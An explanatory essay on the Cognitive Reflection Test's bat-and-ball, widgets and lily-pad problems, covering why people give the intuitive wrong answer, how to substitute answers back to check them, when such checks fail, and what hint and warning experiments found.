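# Substituting answers back into word problems to catch intuitive errors

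## Word problems whose obvious answer is wrong

Wrong answers to an ordinary word problem tend to differ from person to person, but on a small group of problems, the people who go wrong mostly give the same number, and give it quickly. The best known of these is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The task is to work out the ball's price. The number that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05.

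A *condition* is a fact in the problem that any correct answer must satisfy. The bat-and-ball problem has two, one about the sum of the prices and one about the difference between them. A *lure* is the specific wrong answer that a problem brings to mind, here 10 cents. A *substitution check* means putting a proposed answer into the problem and testing whether every condition holds. Most people give the lure, even though it breaks a condition stated in the problem and a substitution check would expose the error with one addition.

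### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011), in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, trace the bat-and-ball problem to *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), a chapter on intuitive judgment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the decision researcher Shane Frederick. The chapter used the problem only as an illustration. In a study of patience at Princeton, people who answered 10 cents were significantly less willing to wait for a larger reward than people who answered 5 cents. This led Frederick to look for similar problems, as he describes in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005). He found two, and he called the set of three the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT).

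If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The obvious answer is 100 minutes, which continues the pattern of matching numbers. The correct answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes and all the machines work at the same time.

In another problem, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake. How long would it take to cover half the lake? The answer is 47 days, because a patch that doubles daily must cover half the lake one day before it covers all of it. The obvious but wrong answer is 24 days, which comes from halving 48.

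Frederick calls these problems easy in the sense that anyone can follow the solution once somebody explains it. The difficulty is getting past the wrong answer that comes to mind first. He gives several pieces of evidence that it does come first. Among the wrong answers people give, 10, 100 and 24 dominate. People who got the bat and ball problem right had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out next to the 5, but nobody had crossed out 5 cents in favour of 10. Respondents who missed a problem also rated it as easier than those who solved it did.

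His remaining evidence is a comparison with a nearly identical problem. A banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel, so the bagel costs 12 cents. The structure is the same as in the bat and ball problem and the arithmetic is, if anything, harder, yet respondents miss the bat and ball far more often. A lack of algebra is unlikely to explain the difference, since both problems need the same algebra. The numbers are a likelier explanation, because $1.10 splits easily into a dollar and ten cents, while 37 cents has no equally obvious split.

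### How often people solve them

Even at selective universities, many students get the bat-and-ball problem wrong. In the text of his 2002 Nobel lecture, Kahneman (2018) reports that 47 of 93 students at Princeton (51 percent) and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan (56 percent) answered it incorrectly.

Frederick gave the whole test to 3,428 people in 35 studies, over 26 months from January 2003. Most were undergraduates, who received $8 for a 45-minute questionnaire. The only instructions on the page were that the problems varied in difficulty and that participants should answer as many as they could. Of all participants, 33 percent solved none of the three problems and 17 percent solved all three. Scores varied widely by location. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 48 percent solved all three and 7 percent solved none, while at the University of Toledo, 5 percent solved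 all three and 64 percent solved none.

Frederick's paper does not break the scores down by question. For that the best source is a meta-analysis, a pooling of many separate studies, by Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei (2015), *Cognitive Reflection Test*. They wrote to members of a society of experimental economists and to researchers whose CRT papers they found through Google Scholar, and asked each for the number of correct answers. This gave them 118 studies with 44,558 participants, from researchers in 21 countries. Branas Garza, Lenkei and Kujal (2019), the journal version under the same title, describes the same pool. Results for single questions were available for 41,004 people:

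| Problem | Lure | Correct answer | People who solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 10 cents | 5 cents | 31.75% |
| Widgets | 100 minutes | 5 minutes | 40.24% |
| Lily pads | 24 days | 47 days | 47.78% |

Writers usually round these figures to 32, 40 and 48 percent. The lowest is for the problem with the simplest arithmetic. In the full pool, 37.5 percent of people solved none of the problems and 18.2 percent solved all of them, so Frederick's American undergraduates were not unusual.

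Some of the studies paid participants for correct answers, and Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that this had no significant effect. The finding is only weak evidence against the idea that people weren't trying, because the researchers did not know how much each study had paid.

Many participants had also probably seen the questions before. Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, warn that researchers have used the CRT so widely, and popular books have repeated the bat-and-ball problem so often, that many subjects already know it. Estimates of the share who had already seen the test range from 44 to 51 percent. These participants score higher, so the rates in the table, if anything, overstate how well people do when they first see the problems. The size of the distortion is less clear. In the meta-analysis, the share of people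 with full marks rose by about one percentage point a year, but most of the evidence for a trend disappeared without the studies run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market where participants can look up the answers.

### Why asking more people does not help

Suppose a group of people estimate the length of a table by eye. Some guess too high and some too low, and if the errors are independent, they partly cancel in the average. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses, so four times as many people give about half the error. This is the usual reason for trusting a crowd's average over one person's guess.

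Whether the errors cancel depends on where they come from. Sundh, Millroth and colleagues (2025), in *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, review two rival models from research on perceptual judgment. In one, different people's decisions on the same task are statistically independent. In the other, their responses are correlated because they have adapted to the same environment and learned to rely on the same cues. The CRT seems to fit the second model much better, since nearly everyone has spent years splitting prices into dollars and cents.

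A little arithmetic shows how much difference this makes. According to Frederick, nearly everyone who avoids 10 cents on the bat and ball answers 5 cents, so as an approximation we can treat these as the only two answers. Suppose each person has a 32 percent chance of being right and nobody confers. Then:

- one person is right 32 percent of the time;
- a majority of three people is right 24 percent of the time;
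- a majority of eleven is right about 10 percent of the time;
- a majority of 101 is right less than once in a thousand tries.

When 32% of people answer 5 cents and 68% answer 10 cents, enlarging the group makes the wrong answer, 10 cents, more likely to win a majority vote. Averaging the answers doesn't help either, because the mean settles near 0.32 × 5 + 0.68 × 10 = 8.4 cents, which nobody proposed and which also fails the problem's conditions.

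A vote picks the correct answer only where more people give it than give the tempting wrong one. That may well be true at a place like MIT. Among Kahneman's 93 Princeton students, 46 were right, so if the other 47 all said 10 cents, the correct answer would have lost by one vote.

Frederick's data suggest that giving more weight to people who find the problem easy would make a vote on the answer less accurate. When he asked respondents what share of other people would solve the bat-and-ball problem, those who had answered 10 cents said 92 percent and those who had answered 5 cents said 62 percent. Both estimates were far too high, but the people who were wrong thought the problem easier. Frederick guesses that those who answered 5 cents had first considered and rejected 10 cents, and knew that not everyone would reject it. Finding the error requires checking the answer against the problem's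 conditions, which one person can do alone.

### The original explanation

Kahneman and Frederick explained the error by dividing mental processes into two kinds, System 1 and System 2, names they borrowed from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. System 1 processes are fast and take little attention; Frederick's example is recognizing a teacher's face. System 2 processes are slow and deliberate, like working out the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places. No number comes to mind immediately for the square root, so there is no wrong answer to reject. With the bat and ball, System 1 produces 10 cents at once. Kahneman and Frederick point out that the total divides naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and that 10 cents is about the right price for a ball. System 2 could reject this answer, but on their account it usually doesn't. The high rate of errors on so easy a problem shows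 "how lightly System 2 monitors the output of System 1", they write in a passage reproduced in the blog essay *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*.

The claim that the intuitive answer comes to mind quickly has good support, since Frederick's crossed-out tens are hard to explain otherwise. The evidence that people monitor that answer only lightly is more indirect. Kahneman and Frederick infer it from the error rate, assuming that anyone who looked again would see the mistake. But the error rate would be the same if many people did look again but had the wrong question in mind or checked only one of the two conditions.

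It is also unclear how much a wrong answer's appeal depends on the problem and how much on the person solving it. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* describes one person's experience of feeling drawn to 10 cents every time but not at all to 100 minutes or 24 days, and attributes the difference to trained intuitions about ratios and exponential growth. If this is right, someone can solve the widgets and lily pads problems quickly and correctly without any monitoring. The meta-analysis by Brañas-Garza and colleagues gives this explanation little support. If education built such intuitions, university students should have their biggest advantage on the widgets and lily pads. But after adjustment for differences between the studies, students beat other participants by about 14 percentage points on the bat and ball, by 7 on the lily pads and not at all on the widgets. Being a student is only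 a rough proxy for mathematical training, however, so this result does not settle the question.

The essay uses an example from a reader's comment to show that wording matters. If a centred block of text is 100 columns wide, and 110 with its margins, how wide is one margin? The calculation is the same as for the ball, but anyone who pictures the page sees two margins and divides the spare 10 columns by two.

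### Two meanings of "substitution"

Kahneman and Frederick's chapter was mainly about *attribute substitution*, which means answering an easier question in place of the one asked. They proposed that it underlies many errors of judgment. It occurs only when the question asked is hard to answer, a related question is easy to answer, and the slower system of thinking fails to detect the switch.

The standard example comes from an experiment that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1973. Participants read a personality sketch of a fictional graduate student called Tom W. Some rated how similar he was to the typical student in each of nine fields, and others rated how likely he was to be studying each field. The likelihood ratings should have depended partly on how many students each field has. Instead they matched the similarity ratings almost perfectly, as they would if participants had judged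 resemblance rather than probability.

According to the theory, people drop the words "more than the ball" from the bat-and-ball problem and solve one in which the two items cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00. The correct answer to that problem is 10 cents.

The word "substitution" has two unrelated meanings here. The theory of attribute substitution tries to explain where the error comes from by proposing that a person replaces the question with an easier one without noticing. In a substitution check, a person keeps the original question, deliberately puts a number in place of the unknown, and looks for a condition that fails. The check works whether or not the theory is true, because 10 cents breaks the condition about the difference however the solver arrived at it. The theory still matters to the check because a solver who has lost the words "more than the ball" may test 10 cents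 against the easier problem, where it passes.

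## How to substitute an answer back, and what a pass proves

A substitution check starts from a *candidate answer*, an answer that someone has proposed and nobody has checked yet. The candidate may come from careful algebra, from a guess or from the first number that sprang to mind, and the check is the same in each case. It has five steps:

1. List the conditions in the problem one by one.
2. Put the candidate in place of the unknown it stands for.
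3. If the problem has other unknowns, use one condition for each of them to work out its value.
4. Test every condition that step 3 did not use.
5. Confirm that the number is the quantity in the question, in the right unit.

If any condition fails in step 4, the candidate is wrong.

In the bat-and-ball problem, the two prices add up to $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Given a candidate price for the ball, either condition can be used to find the bat's price and the other to test the result, so there are two ways to run the check. The Association for Psychological Science's *A New Twist on a Classic Puzzle*, a short explainer, uses the difference to find the bat's price. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, which is too much. Some of the readers who commented on the explainer used the total instead. They got $1.00 for the bat and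 noticed that this is only 90 cents more than the ball.

| Ball | Condition used to find the bat | Bat | Condition left to test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | difference of $1.00 | $1.10 | total of $1.10 | $1.20, fails |
| 10 cents | total of $1.10 | $1.00 | difference of $1.00 | $0.90, fails |
| 5 cents | difference of $1.00 | $1.05 | total of $1.10 | $1.10, passes |
| 5 cents | total of $1.10 | $1.05 | difference of $1.00 | $1.00, passes |

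The choice of route cannot change whether an answer passes. If the ball costs *b* cents, the first route gives a total of 2*b* + 100, which should be 110, and the second gives a difference of 110 − 2*b*, which should be 100. Both results are off by the same amount, and both are correct only when *b* is 5.

### The check that always passes

Suppose a solver subtracts the ball's price from the $1.10 total to get the bat's price, then checks that the two prices add up to $1.10. This check passes for any ball price. A ball at 10 cents gives a bat at $1.00 and a total of $1.10, and a ball at 30 cents gives a bat at 80 cents and the same total. If the ball costs *b* cents, the solver has computed *b* + (110 − *b*), which is always 110.

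This empty check is easy to mistake for the real one because it also includes an addition that produces a number from the problem. A check of the other condition is just as empty if the solver adds a dollar to the ball's price to get the bat's and then confirms that the bat costs a dollar more. Solvers can avoid this by keeping track of which condition they used in step 3, because checking that condition again can't show whether the answer is right.

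*The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes a solver from an interview study who began with 10 cents and then rejected it because the prices did not add up to €1.10. Checking the total can only have exposed the error because the solver had found the bat's price by adding the required difference to the ball's price. Someone who had the bat at €1.00 would have got a total of €1.10 and found nothing wrong.

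When a problem has as many conditions as unknowns, substituting a candidate answer normally provides only one real test, because finding the other unknowns uses up all the other conditions. The bat-and-ball problem has two unknowns and two conditions, so one condition is used to find the second price and the other tests the candidate. In a problem with three prices and three conditions, two conditions are used to find the other two prices, which again leaves one test. Skipping that test, or repeating a used condition in its place, leaves the candidate unchecked.

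If a solver proposes both prices at once, say 10 cents and $1.00, there is nothing left to derive, and both conditions need testing. These prices have the correct total but the wrong difference. Testing only the total is a *partial check*, one that covers only some of the conditions. A partial check can catch some errors, such as 20 cents and $1.00, but this one would miss the error in 10 cents and $1.00, and people often stop after checking the total.

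### The widgets and the lily pads

The conditions of the bat-and-ball problem translate into arithmetic almost word for word, but the other two CRT problems need some interpretation before you can test an answer.

In the widgets problem, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and the lure for 100 machines making 100 widgets is 100 minutes. Substituting the lure back gives "100 machines take 100 minutes to make 100 widgets", which is consistent by itself and even resembles the given fact. To test it, the solver has to assume that the machines all work at the same time, independently and at a steady pace. The 100 machines are then 20 groups of five, each making 5 widgets every 5 minutes. In 100 minutes each group makes 100 widgets, so the 20 groups make 2,000 instead of the required 100. With the correct answer of 5 minutes, each group makes 5 widgets and the 20 groups make exactly 100.

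The lily pad problem is easier to check. The patch doubles every day and covers the lake on day 48, and the intuitive answer for when it covers half the lake is day 24. If that were right, the patch would cover the whole lake on day 25, which is 23 days too early. The answer of day 47 passes the check because one more doubling fills the lake on day 48.

A solver could also run this check backwards, starting from a full lake on day 48 and halving the patch once for each day. After 24 halvings, on day 24, the patch covers about one part in 16.8 million of the lake. The result is the same, but the forward check needs only one doubling. When a solver can choose which condition to use in step 3 and which to test in step 4, it makes sense to pick the easier arithmetic.

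In the lily pad and widget problems, the interpretation matters more than the arithmetic. A solver who pictures the patch growing by an equal area each day will reason that each half of the lake takes 24 days to cover, and will find that 24 passes. The check tests the number against the solver's understanding of the problem, so if that understanding is wrong, the check can give the wrong result. The bat-and-ball problem leaves less for the solver to interpret than the widget problem does, so this is less likely to happen there, but it still can.

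### When a pass proves the answer

A correct answer must satisfy every condition in the problem, so a number that fails one is wrong, even if it satisfies all the others. This assumes the solver has read the condition properly and done the arithmetic correctly.

A pass shows only that the candidate is *a* solution, a number that fits all the conditions. To conclude that it is *the* answer, the solver also needs to know that no other number fits them. If the conditions have exactly one solution, a candidate is correct if and only if it passes all of them.

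Each of the three CRT problems has exactly one solution, and a solver can see that without solving the problem. If the ball costs *b* cents, the bat and ball together cost 2*b* + 100 cents. This total rises with *b*, so it equals 110 for only one value of *b*. The number of widgets that 100 machines make rises with every minute they run, so it reaches 100 only once. The lily patch grows every day, so it covers half the lake on only one day. A solver who has noticed this and then finds that 5 cents passes the check has proved that the ball costs 5 cents, even if the 5 was a guess.

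Counting conditions is a rougher guide. In *How to Solve It*, a handbook on problem solving, Pólya (1945) explains that when the conditions are linear equations, fewer equations than unknowns will not determine the unknowns, but an equal number usually will. An equal number can fail because two conditions may contain the same information. Suppose the bat-and-ball problem stated that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that two bats and two balls cost $2.20. There would be two conditions and two unknowns, but every way of splitting $1.10 would pass.

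A problem may also have several solutions. Pólya works through an equation that 3, −3, 2 and −2 all satisfy. Substituting 3 and getting a pass is enough if the task is to find one such number, but it doesn't show that three others exist if the task is to find them all. Some readers who commented on the Association for Psychological Science explainer in effect gave the bat-and-ball problem several solutions by taking "costs $1.00 more" to mean "costs at least $1.00 more". They objected that the ball might cost 4 cents and the bat $1.06. On that reading they were right, since any price for the ball up to 5 cents would work.

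Leaving out a condition has a similar effect. In one of Pólya's dialogues, a teacher asks a student to draw a square inside a triangle, with two corners on the base and one on each of the other sides. The student easily draws squares of different sizes with three corners on the triangle. Someone who tested only those three corners would accept every one. Pólya recommends dropping part of the condition on purpose when looking for the solution, because the student can then watch how the fourth corner moves as the square grows, but doing this in a check lets wrong answers pass.

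The missing condition may be one the problem does not state. If 100 pupils are going on a trip and each bus holds 40, then 2.5 buses passes the obvious test, because 2.5 × 40 = 100. The solver has to add the condition that buses come in whole numbers.

A solver can also lose a condition partway through a calculation. Suppose a number reduced by 2 equals its own positive square root, or *x* − 2 = √*x*. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives *x*² − 5*x* + 4 = 0, which both 1 and 4 satisfy. In the original problem, 4 passes because 4 − 2 and √4 are both 2, but 1 fails because 1 − 2 is −1 and √1 is 1. Squaring introduced 1 as a solution because −1 and 1 have the same square. Pólya describes the general danger that replacing the proposed condition with a wider one adds extra solutions, and replacing it with a narrower one loses some. Substituting into the problem as originally stated, rather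 than into a later equation, catches the extra solutions but can't recover lost ones. A solver who divides *x*² = 3*x* by *x* gets 3, which passes, but misses the other solution, 0.

Step 5 guards against a different mistake, reporting the wrong quantity. A solver may correctly find prices of $1.05 and 5 cents, confirm that they satisfy both conditions, and then report $1.05, even though the question was about the ball. Substituting $1.05 as the price of the ball would have exposed the error, since the bat would then cost $2.05 and the total would be $3.10. Units can cause a similar error. Several of the commenters wrote the ball's price as ".5", meaning 5 cents, but a price of half a dollar makes the total $2.00.

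Finally, even a conclusive pass shows only that the number is right, not that the reasoning behind it was sound, because a lucky guess would also pass. This matters more for a student who is about to use the same reasoning on the next problem than for someone who only wants the price of the ball.

### Using a failed check to repair the answer

A failed check reveals more than that the candidate is wrong. The size of the miss often shows how far to move.

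If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs a dollar more, the total is $1.20, which is 10 cents too high. The bat must still cost exactly a dollar more than the ball, so each cent taken off the ball's price also comes off the bat's and lowers the total by two cents. Removing the 10-cent excess therefore means lowering the ball's price by 5 cents, to 5 cents. The tempting correction, taking the full 10 cents off the ball, would make the ball free and the bat $1.00, leaving the total 10 cents too low.

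The solver can also hold the total at $1.10 and reach the same correction. If the ball is 10 cents, the difference is 90 cents, which is 10 cents short of the required $1.00. Moving one cent from the ball's price to the bat's widens the difference by two cents, so the solver should move five. One commenter described this as splitting the missing 10 cents equally between the two items.

Mathematicians call this approach *false position*. The solver substitutes a value that is probably wrong, then uses the error to correct it. The method is much older than algebraic notation. The Rhind papyrus, an Egyptian collection of worked problems that a scribe copied in about 1550 BC, asks for a quantity that makes 15 when a quarter of itself is added. The solver tries 4, because a quarter of it is a whole number, and gets 4 + 1 = 5. The target of 15 is three times as large, so the quantity must be three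 times 4, or 12. Substituting 12 confirms the answer, since 12 + 3 = 15.

Scaling the guess like this works when the result is proportional to the guess, meaning that doubling one doubles the other. In the widgets problem, a guess of 100 minutes gives 2,000 widgets, which is 20 times too many, and dividing 100 minutes by 20 gives the correct 5. Scaling doesn't work for the bat and ball problem because $1.00 of the total stays fixed when the ball's price changes. Scaling 10 cents by 110/120 gives about 9.2 cents, which still fails badly.

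For problems with a fixed part, there is a version with two guesses. It appears in *The Nine Chapters on the Mathematical Art*, a Chinese work about two thousand years old. One of the commenters on the Association for Psychological Science explainer happened to supply suitable guesses. The commenter tried 2 cents for the ball, which gives a total of 104, and then 6 cents, which gives 112, and concluded that only 5 would do. The old rule gets there mechanically. The guess of 2 falls short by 6, and the guess of 6 is over by 2. Multiply each guess by the other guess's error, add the results, and divide by the sum of the errors:

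(2 × 2 + 6 × 6) ÷ (6 + 2) = 40 ÷ 8 = 5.

With two guesses, the solver never has to write down 2*b* + 100. Anyone who can write that expression could set it equal to 110 and solve it directly, without starting from a wrong guess. Two trial totals give the same relationship (4 cents more on the ball adds 8 cents to the total), and finding them takes only addition. The lily pad problem takes even less work. Half cover on day 24 means full cover on day 25, which is 23 days early. Moving one date moves the other by the same amount, so the half-cover day should be 24 + 23 = 47.

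These corrections are exact only when equal changes in the guess produce equal changes in the result. For the number whose square is 30, the guesses 5 and 6 give 25 and 36, and the rule yields about 5.45, whose square is about 29.75. This is closer than either guess but not exact, so the solver would have to repeat the process. Substituting the repaired answer back shows whether it is exact, and can also catch a new mistake made during the repair.

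### What Pólya recommends

Pólya's book has sold more than a million copies, and much of the standard classroom advice about checking comes from it. He divides problem solving into four phases: understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying it out and looking back. He observes that even fairly good students skip the last phase and shut their books once they have written down the solution, and that students very frequently fail to check the result at all. These are a teacher's observations, and he gives no counts.

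The book's one-page list of questions covers most of the procedure above, but spreads it over different phases. At the start, Pólya tells the solver to separate the parts of the condition and write them down, which is step 1. He also asks whether the condition is sufficient to determine the unknown, and what a pass proves depends on the answer. During planning he asks "Did you use the whole condition?", and at the end he asks whether the solver can check the result.

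Somewhat surprisingly, his entry on checking a result does not describe putting the number back into the problem. He is more interested in problems "in letters", where the data are symbols and the result is a formula, because a formula allows many more tests. His main example is the diagonal of a box with edges *a*, *b* and *c*, which is the square root of *a*² + *b*² + *c*². The formula should use all three edges and stay the same when they change places, since no edge is special. It should become the formula for the diagonal of a flat rectangle when *c* shrinks to zero, give a longer diagonal when the height grows, and still hold after a change from feet to inches. Failing any of these tests would reveal a serious flaw. Pólya thinks that passing a series of them gives the student a kind of experimental evidence in addition to the derivation.

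Most of these tests would miss the error in the bat-and-ball problem. Let *T* be the total price and *D* the difference. The correct price of the ball is (*T* − *D*) ÷ 2, and the intuitive answer, *T* − *D*, comes from forgetting to halve. This faulty formula uses both given numbers, works in dollars as well as cents, makes the ball cheaper as the difference grows, and correctly makes it free when the difference equals the total. It fails when *D* is zero. Two items with the same price and a total of $1.10 should cost 55 cents each, but the formula gives $1.10 for the ball. A solver would need some luck or experience to choose the test that exposes the error. Substitution requires no such choice because the conditions to test are already in the problem.

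"Did you use all the data?" has the same weakness here, because the person who answers 10 cents has used both numbers. They have overlooked the phrase "more than the ball", and asking about the whole condition is more likely to remind them of it. Pólya adds that both questions suit only "perfectly stated" problems, with nothing missing and nothing superfluous. Textbook problems are supposed to be like that, but he warns that practical problems usually aren't.

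Later teaching material is more direct. *The Four-step Problem-solving Process*, a student summary that follows Pólya's phases, advises checking the result in the original problem, then interpreting it there and asking whether it makes sense.

Whether this kind of advice helps is less certain. In his 1990 foreword to Pólya's book, the mathematician Ian Stewart reports that coaches for the International Mathematical Olympiad had concluded that students learn to solve problems through talent and a great deal of practice, not by following Pólya's strategies. Stewart still defends the strategies, but as guidelines that teachers have to expand into more specific tactics for particular kinds of problem. "Check your answer" seems to need expanding in this way, because a student could obey it by running the empty check.

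### Repeating, estimating and solving again

Most people probably understand checking as going over the working a second time. This catches slips, such as a miscopied digit or a forgotten carry, but it does much less to catch a mistake in setting up the problem. Someone who got 10 cents by taking $1.00 from $1.10 can repeat the subtraction and find no error, because the subtraction is correct. Pólya advises against mere repetition because "where we stumbled once, there we are likely to stumble again". If the solver must go through the whole argument again, he suggests at least changing the order or grouping of the steps. Substitution goes further by starting from the answer and working towards the given facts. In the bat and ball problem, this replaces the subtraction with an addition that the solver has not yet done. Pólya uses a similar reversal to invent new exercises, treating the old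 unknown as given and one of the old data as unknown, and language models can check answers in the same way.

An estimate compares the answer with what the solver knows about the world. It doesn't need the problem's conditions, which makes it useful against gross errors. Pólya mentions students who calmly find that a boat is 16,130 feet long, or that its captain, whom they know to be a grandfather, is 8 years and 2 months old. He attributes this to indifference towards artificial problems rather than stupidity. But an estimate can only reject answers that look absurd, so it would miss the wrong answer of 10 cents in the bat-and-ball puzzle, because that is a reasonable price for a ball.

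The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment, published in 2014, in which Bastien Trémolière and Wim De Neys gave participants one of two versions of the problem. In one, a Rolls-Royce and a Ferrari cost $190,000 together, and the Rolls-Royce costs $100,000 more than the Ferrari. In the other, the cars are a Ferrari and a Ford, and the Ferrari costs $100,000 more. In both, the intuitive answer for the price of the cheaper car is $90,000, and the correct answer is $45,000. Significantly more people solved the Ford version, presumably because $90,000 is a strange price for a Ford and made them think again. In the Rolls-Royce version, knowing what cars cost may even have worked against the correct answer, since $45,000 is very cheap for a Ferrari. Substitution catches the error in both versions. If the cheaper car costs $90,000, the other costs $190,000, and together they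 cost $280,000 instead of $190,000.

Solving the problem again by another method is the most demanding of these checks. Pólya compares it to touching an object after having seen it, and thinks two proofs are better than one. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* has a second method for the bat and ball. Adding the ball's price to the bat's makes 110 cents, and subtracting it from the bat's gives 100. The bat's price is therefore halfway between 100 and 110, at 105, which leaves 5 for the ball. A solver who first got 5 by algebra now has a separate reason to believe it, and perhaps understands better why it is right.

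However, a second method takes about as much skill as the first. Many people who can do the addition in a substitution check would not think of the halfway argument or know how to set up the equations. Agreement between two methods is also not quite proof, since both may start from the same misreading, although substitution has the same weakness. If one method gives 10 cents and the other gives 5, the solver knows that at least one is wrong, and can find out which by putting each number back into the problem.

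## Why people who can check still miss the error

To see that 10 cents is wrong, a person must be able to substitute it back into the problem, choose to do so, and then judge the result correctly. Kahneman and Frederick thought people don't choose to check because they barely examine their first answer. If they are right, getting people to look again should remove most of the errors.

Frederick later tested this with Andrew Meyer, a marketing researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, in *The formation and revision of intuitions* (2023). The paper covers 59 new studies with 72,310 participants, mostly on the bat-and-ball problem, according to its abstract, which is reproduced in the blog post *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams* (2023).

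Practically everyone can check prices of $1.00 and 10 cents, which takes one addition and one subtraction. Meyer and Frederick therefore argue, in a passage quoted in the economics blog post *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), that people who answer 10 cents either aren't doing these sums or are doing them and drawing the wrong conclusion. A reminder to check should help people who haven't checked, but it would do much less for those who have checked and wrongly accepted the answer.

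### Attempts to make people check

Meyer and Frederick first tested warnings. In five studies with 3,219 participants, they randomly assigned people to see the problem alone or with one of four warnings. Two studies gave students the problem on paper, and the other three surveyed a broader population online. Only 13 percent of people solved the problem without a warning, compared with 23 percent of those who read "Be careful! Many people miss this problem". The effect of the other wordings ranged from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 17. The researchers concluded that the warnings had either failed to make people check or led to a check that wasn't good enough to fix the error.

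A warning doesn't identify the wrong answer, so researchers next ruled it out explicitly in eight experiments with 7,766 participants. In five of them, people who saw "HINT: 10 cents is not the answer" next to the blank solved the bat-and-ball problem more often than people without the hint, by 17 to 23 percentage points. In the other three, everyone answered first, then saw the hint and could revise, which raised the share of correct answers by 16 to 22 points. But many people, and in some experiments most, still failed to reach the correct answer of 5 cents.

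Two further studies used a total of $110 and a difference of $100, which makes the lure $10 and the correct answer $5. One version asked people to "consider whether the answer could be $5" before responding. The other told them the answer was $5 and asked them to enter 5 in the blank. *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless*, a post on another economics blog, Marginal Revolution, prints the exact wording.

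| What people read with the problem | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A warning | 3,219 in five studies | 13% correct without, 23% with the simplest warning |
| "HINT: 10 cents is not the answer" | 7,766 in eight studies | 16 to 23 points more correct answers |
| A request to consider $5 | 2,002 | 31% correct |
| The answer, with an instruction to enter it | 1,001 | 77% entered it |

The request to consider $5 is the closest of these to a substitution check. It gave respondents the right number to test, and they only had to add $100 to get the bat's price and then add the two prices. The suggestion more than doubled the share of correct answers, which must have been below 16 percent without it. Even so, 69 percent got the problem wrong, and they can't have failed because the right number never occurred to them.

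Giving people more time doesn't seem to help much either. In *The perks of having second thoughts*, an article from his university, CUHK Business School, Meyer reports that time pressure greatly reduces the share of people who solve the problem, but encouraging them to take longer has little effect. People need time to solve it, but those who have time don't necessarily use it for a check that works.

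### Careless and hopeless answers

Researchers usually sort people by this problem into those who reflect and those who go with their intuition. Meyer and Frederick use the hint to divide the intuitive group. They call people "reflective" if they solve the problem on the first try, "careless" if they answer 10 but change to 5 when they learn that 10 is wrong, and "hopeless" if they can't or won't work out the correct answer even then. In the experiments where people answered twice, the gain of 16 to 22 points is roughly the share of careless people. An ordinary CRT score doesn't separate the careless from the hopeless, although a second look helps only the careless.

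Frederick had not expected a large hopeless group. He wrote in his 2005 paper that catching the error is "tantamount to solving the problem". *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, a study of what the CRT measures, quotes this remark as the common assumption among researchers. The hint experiments are evidence against it, though perhaps weaker evidence than they first appear. This is because people who read the hint learn only that one number is wrong, while a failed substitution check also shows how far off the answer is.

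"Hopeless" also covers both people who are unwilling to do the sum and people who are unable to, because they look the same in the data.

### Whether the respondents were trying

Some of the 23 percent of people who failed to enter a number they had just been given may not have been reading. A writer at Marginal Revolution would have liked a version that paid for correct answers, since some people may have been joking, but doubts that this explains the results. A contributor to *A Bat and Ball made me Sad*, an online discussion of the findings, thinks 23 percent is too high for jokers alone, but adds that most ways of recruiting participants bring in many who just want to finish quickly. *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams* suggests distrust instead. Psychologists sometimes deceive participants, so a person who felt sure of $10 might have taken the instruction to enter 5 as a test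 of conviction.

By a rough calculation, inattention would account for only a third of the errors. Suppose that the 23 percent of people who failed to enter the 5 were not reading, and that the same share were not reading in the study that asked people to consider $5. If all the correct answers came from the other 77 percent, then 31 out of 77 attentive people solved the problem, or about 40 percent, and most of them were still wrong. The estimate could be off in either direction. An instruction that gives away the answer may invite jokes or suspicion that an ordinary question does not. Some of the people who failed to enter 5 also gave the intuitive answer, 10, which is hard to get from $110 and $100 without reading the numbers.

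Some evidence suggests that people can do considerably better when they have a reason to try. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 450 people recruited online seven problems of the CRT type. An AI assistant was available for most of the problems, but each person had to solve one, placed at random in the set, without it. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out after each problem whether they had been right. They solved the unaided problem 64.2 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent for participants who got neither money nor feedback.

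This is a bigger effect than any of Meyer and Frederick's warnings had. But the design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and not all seven problems were like the bat and ball. The meta-analysis by Brañas-Garza and colleagues found no significant effect of payment, so it is doubtful that a few cents alone would have the same effect. Still, it would be a mistake to read the low scores in unpaid surveys as the best people can do.

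### When the check gives the wrong verdict

One of Meyer and Frederick's experiments, as CUHK Business School describes it, separated whether people could do the arithmetic from whether they used it. One group read that a bat cost $100 and a ball cost $10. Another group had to solve the bat-and-ball problem and give both prices, and most answered $100 and $10. The researchers then asked everyone whether the two prices differed by $100.

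About three quarters of the people who had come up with the prices $100 and $10 themselves went on to argue that the two differ by $100. Hardly anyone who had been given the same prices made that mistake.

The comparison is slightly uneven, since the researchers gave the prices to everyone in one group, while in the other group only people who had already made a mistake came up with them. That can't explain much of the gap. More than half of the second group came up with these prices, and three quarters of those people went wrong, which is over a third of the whole group. If a third of people were simply bad at subtracting 10 from 100, far more of those who received the prices would have gone wrong.

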